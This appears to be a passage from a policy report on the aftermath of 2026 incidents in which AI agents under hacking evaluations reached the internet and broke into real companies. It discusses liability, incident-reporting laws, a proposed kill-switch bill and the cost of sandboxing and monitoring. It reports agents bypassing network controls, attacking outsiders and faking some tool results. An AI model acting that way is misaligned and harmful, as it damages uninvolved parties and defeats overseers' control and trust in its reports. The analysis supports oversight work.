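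A criminal conviction is difficult when evaluators told an agent to attack only a fictional company and did not know it had reached a real one. Their legal position would be much worse if they learned of the attack and let it continue. But only a system's owner, or someone acting for the owner, can give an agent permission to enter it, so an evaluator's good intentions and a contract with the model's developer are not enough.

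A victim might have a better chance with a civil claim for negligence, which does not require intent. The victim would have to show that the evaluator or developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused its loss. Many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could be a serious obstacle for a company that paid investigators and replaced passwords but suffered no physical damage. The US computer-fraud law also allows some civil claims, usually when losses reach $5,000 in a year, but the victim still has to prove a violation.

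The July incidents make future legal claims easier because an evaluator who runs a similar test can no longer plausibly argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent attacking an outsider. Courts may also treat the new industry practices as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so an evaluator could find it hard to justify leaving out a ten-second connection check.

A developer and an evaluator can agree by contract which of them pays. Anthropic and Irregular both failed to notice that their test environments had internet access, so a useful contract would name who checks the connection and who can stop a run. It should also cover the cost of telling victims and repairing their systems. The contract cannot take away a victim's right to sue either organisation.

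### Reporting laws and the proposed kill switch

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
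- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing published about the 2026 break-ins suggests harm on that scale, or any deaths or injuries, so only the last category could plausibly apply.

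OpenAI's incident comes closest to what the law covers, because agents bypassed the company's controls and METR found some faked tool results. ExploitGym tests hacking, so it was not designed to make agents deceive OpenAI. But getting around a network restriction is not necessarily deception, and a regulator would also have to find a materially greater catastrophic risk. In Anthropic's and UK AISI's incidents, the models mainly acted against outsiders. UK AISI is not a frontier developer, so any duty to report would fall on the company that made the model. The law could leave out most test incidents in which an agent breaks into a real company.

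New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered a model acting without a user's request, if this demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would have fit the Hugging Face break-in better. Later amendments brought the act's definitions close to California's, so it likely has the same gap.

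Both companies and the institute disclosed their July incidents fairly quickly after finding them. Anthropic published its first account six days after finding its first three cases, and UK AISI published seven days after its alert. These two reports would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one, although an organisation can usually notify a regulator sooner than it can publish a report. OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for disclosure. Voluntary rules like this one can cover cases that the law omits, but a company can change them.

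Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. It was still a proposal in late September, when Stan also described a rival bill that would leave control of shutdowns with the companies. Senator Rand Paul had blocked the rival bill.

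The Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing needs limits, because the break-in that prompted the bill began in a structured test. The exclusion is reasonable when an evaluator asks a model to escape from one sandbox into another, since without it a successful safety test could lead to a shutdown order. It should stop applying once an agent affects a system whose owner has not agreed to take part. Otherwise, a developer could call a dangerous run a test and avoid the order when outsiders most needed it.

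### What the new standard costs a small evaluator

A small evaluator could immediately follow the rules that take the least work. Closing the connection, checking with a script that it is closed, and writing a clear scope might take a day or two. UK AISI also publishes its sandboxing tools, which saves some engineering work.

The remaining costs could be much larger. Suppose a small group plans a hacking test with 50 tasks and $100,000 of computing. Monitoring at OpenAI's average rate would add $20,000. A search for sandbox flaws that used as much computing as the test would add $100,000. Checking that the tasks can be solved would add $50,000 if an expert spent ten hours on each one at $100 an hour. The total would be $270,000, before legal advice or insurance.

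Staff coverage could cost even more. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which requires at least five full-time employees once holidays and illness are included. At $150,000 each, five employees would cost $750,000 a year. A small group can avoid most of this cost by running tests only during working hours or by letting the monitor stop them automatically. Testing only during working hours would take longer, and automatic stops would lose some runs to false alarms, but either choice is much better than leaving alerts unanswered overnight.

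Many of these costs don't depend on how many models an evaluator tests, so large organisations can absorb them more easily. Benchmark designers could reduce them by publishing proof that each task is solvable while keeping the solutions private. Several evaluators could also share one well-tested sandbox and a team to monitor it. They would need to check the sandbox regularly, because the Irregular incidents showed how one mistake in a shared environment can affect several developers' tests.

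A developer could instead let small evaluators use its secure environment for free. This would remove most of the expense, but the developer could see the tests in advance, restrict the tools or end access after an unwelcome result. A public institute would be a better host because it does not sell the models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments. Providing a shared sandbox would be a practical way to support those assessments.

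Most academic work can avoid the full standard, because Anthropic's rules do not apply to people who test models with their normal safeguards. For example, these researchers can study how an office assistant handles a suspicious email without paying for a second sandbox, though they still have to protect anyone the assistant might contact. Groups that want to measure an unreleased model's full hacking ability probably can't afford the new standard on a typical research grant, so without shared facilities, developers, public institutes and a few well-funded companies will do most of this work.
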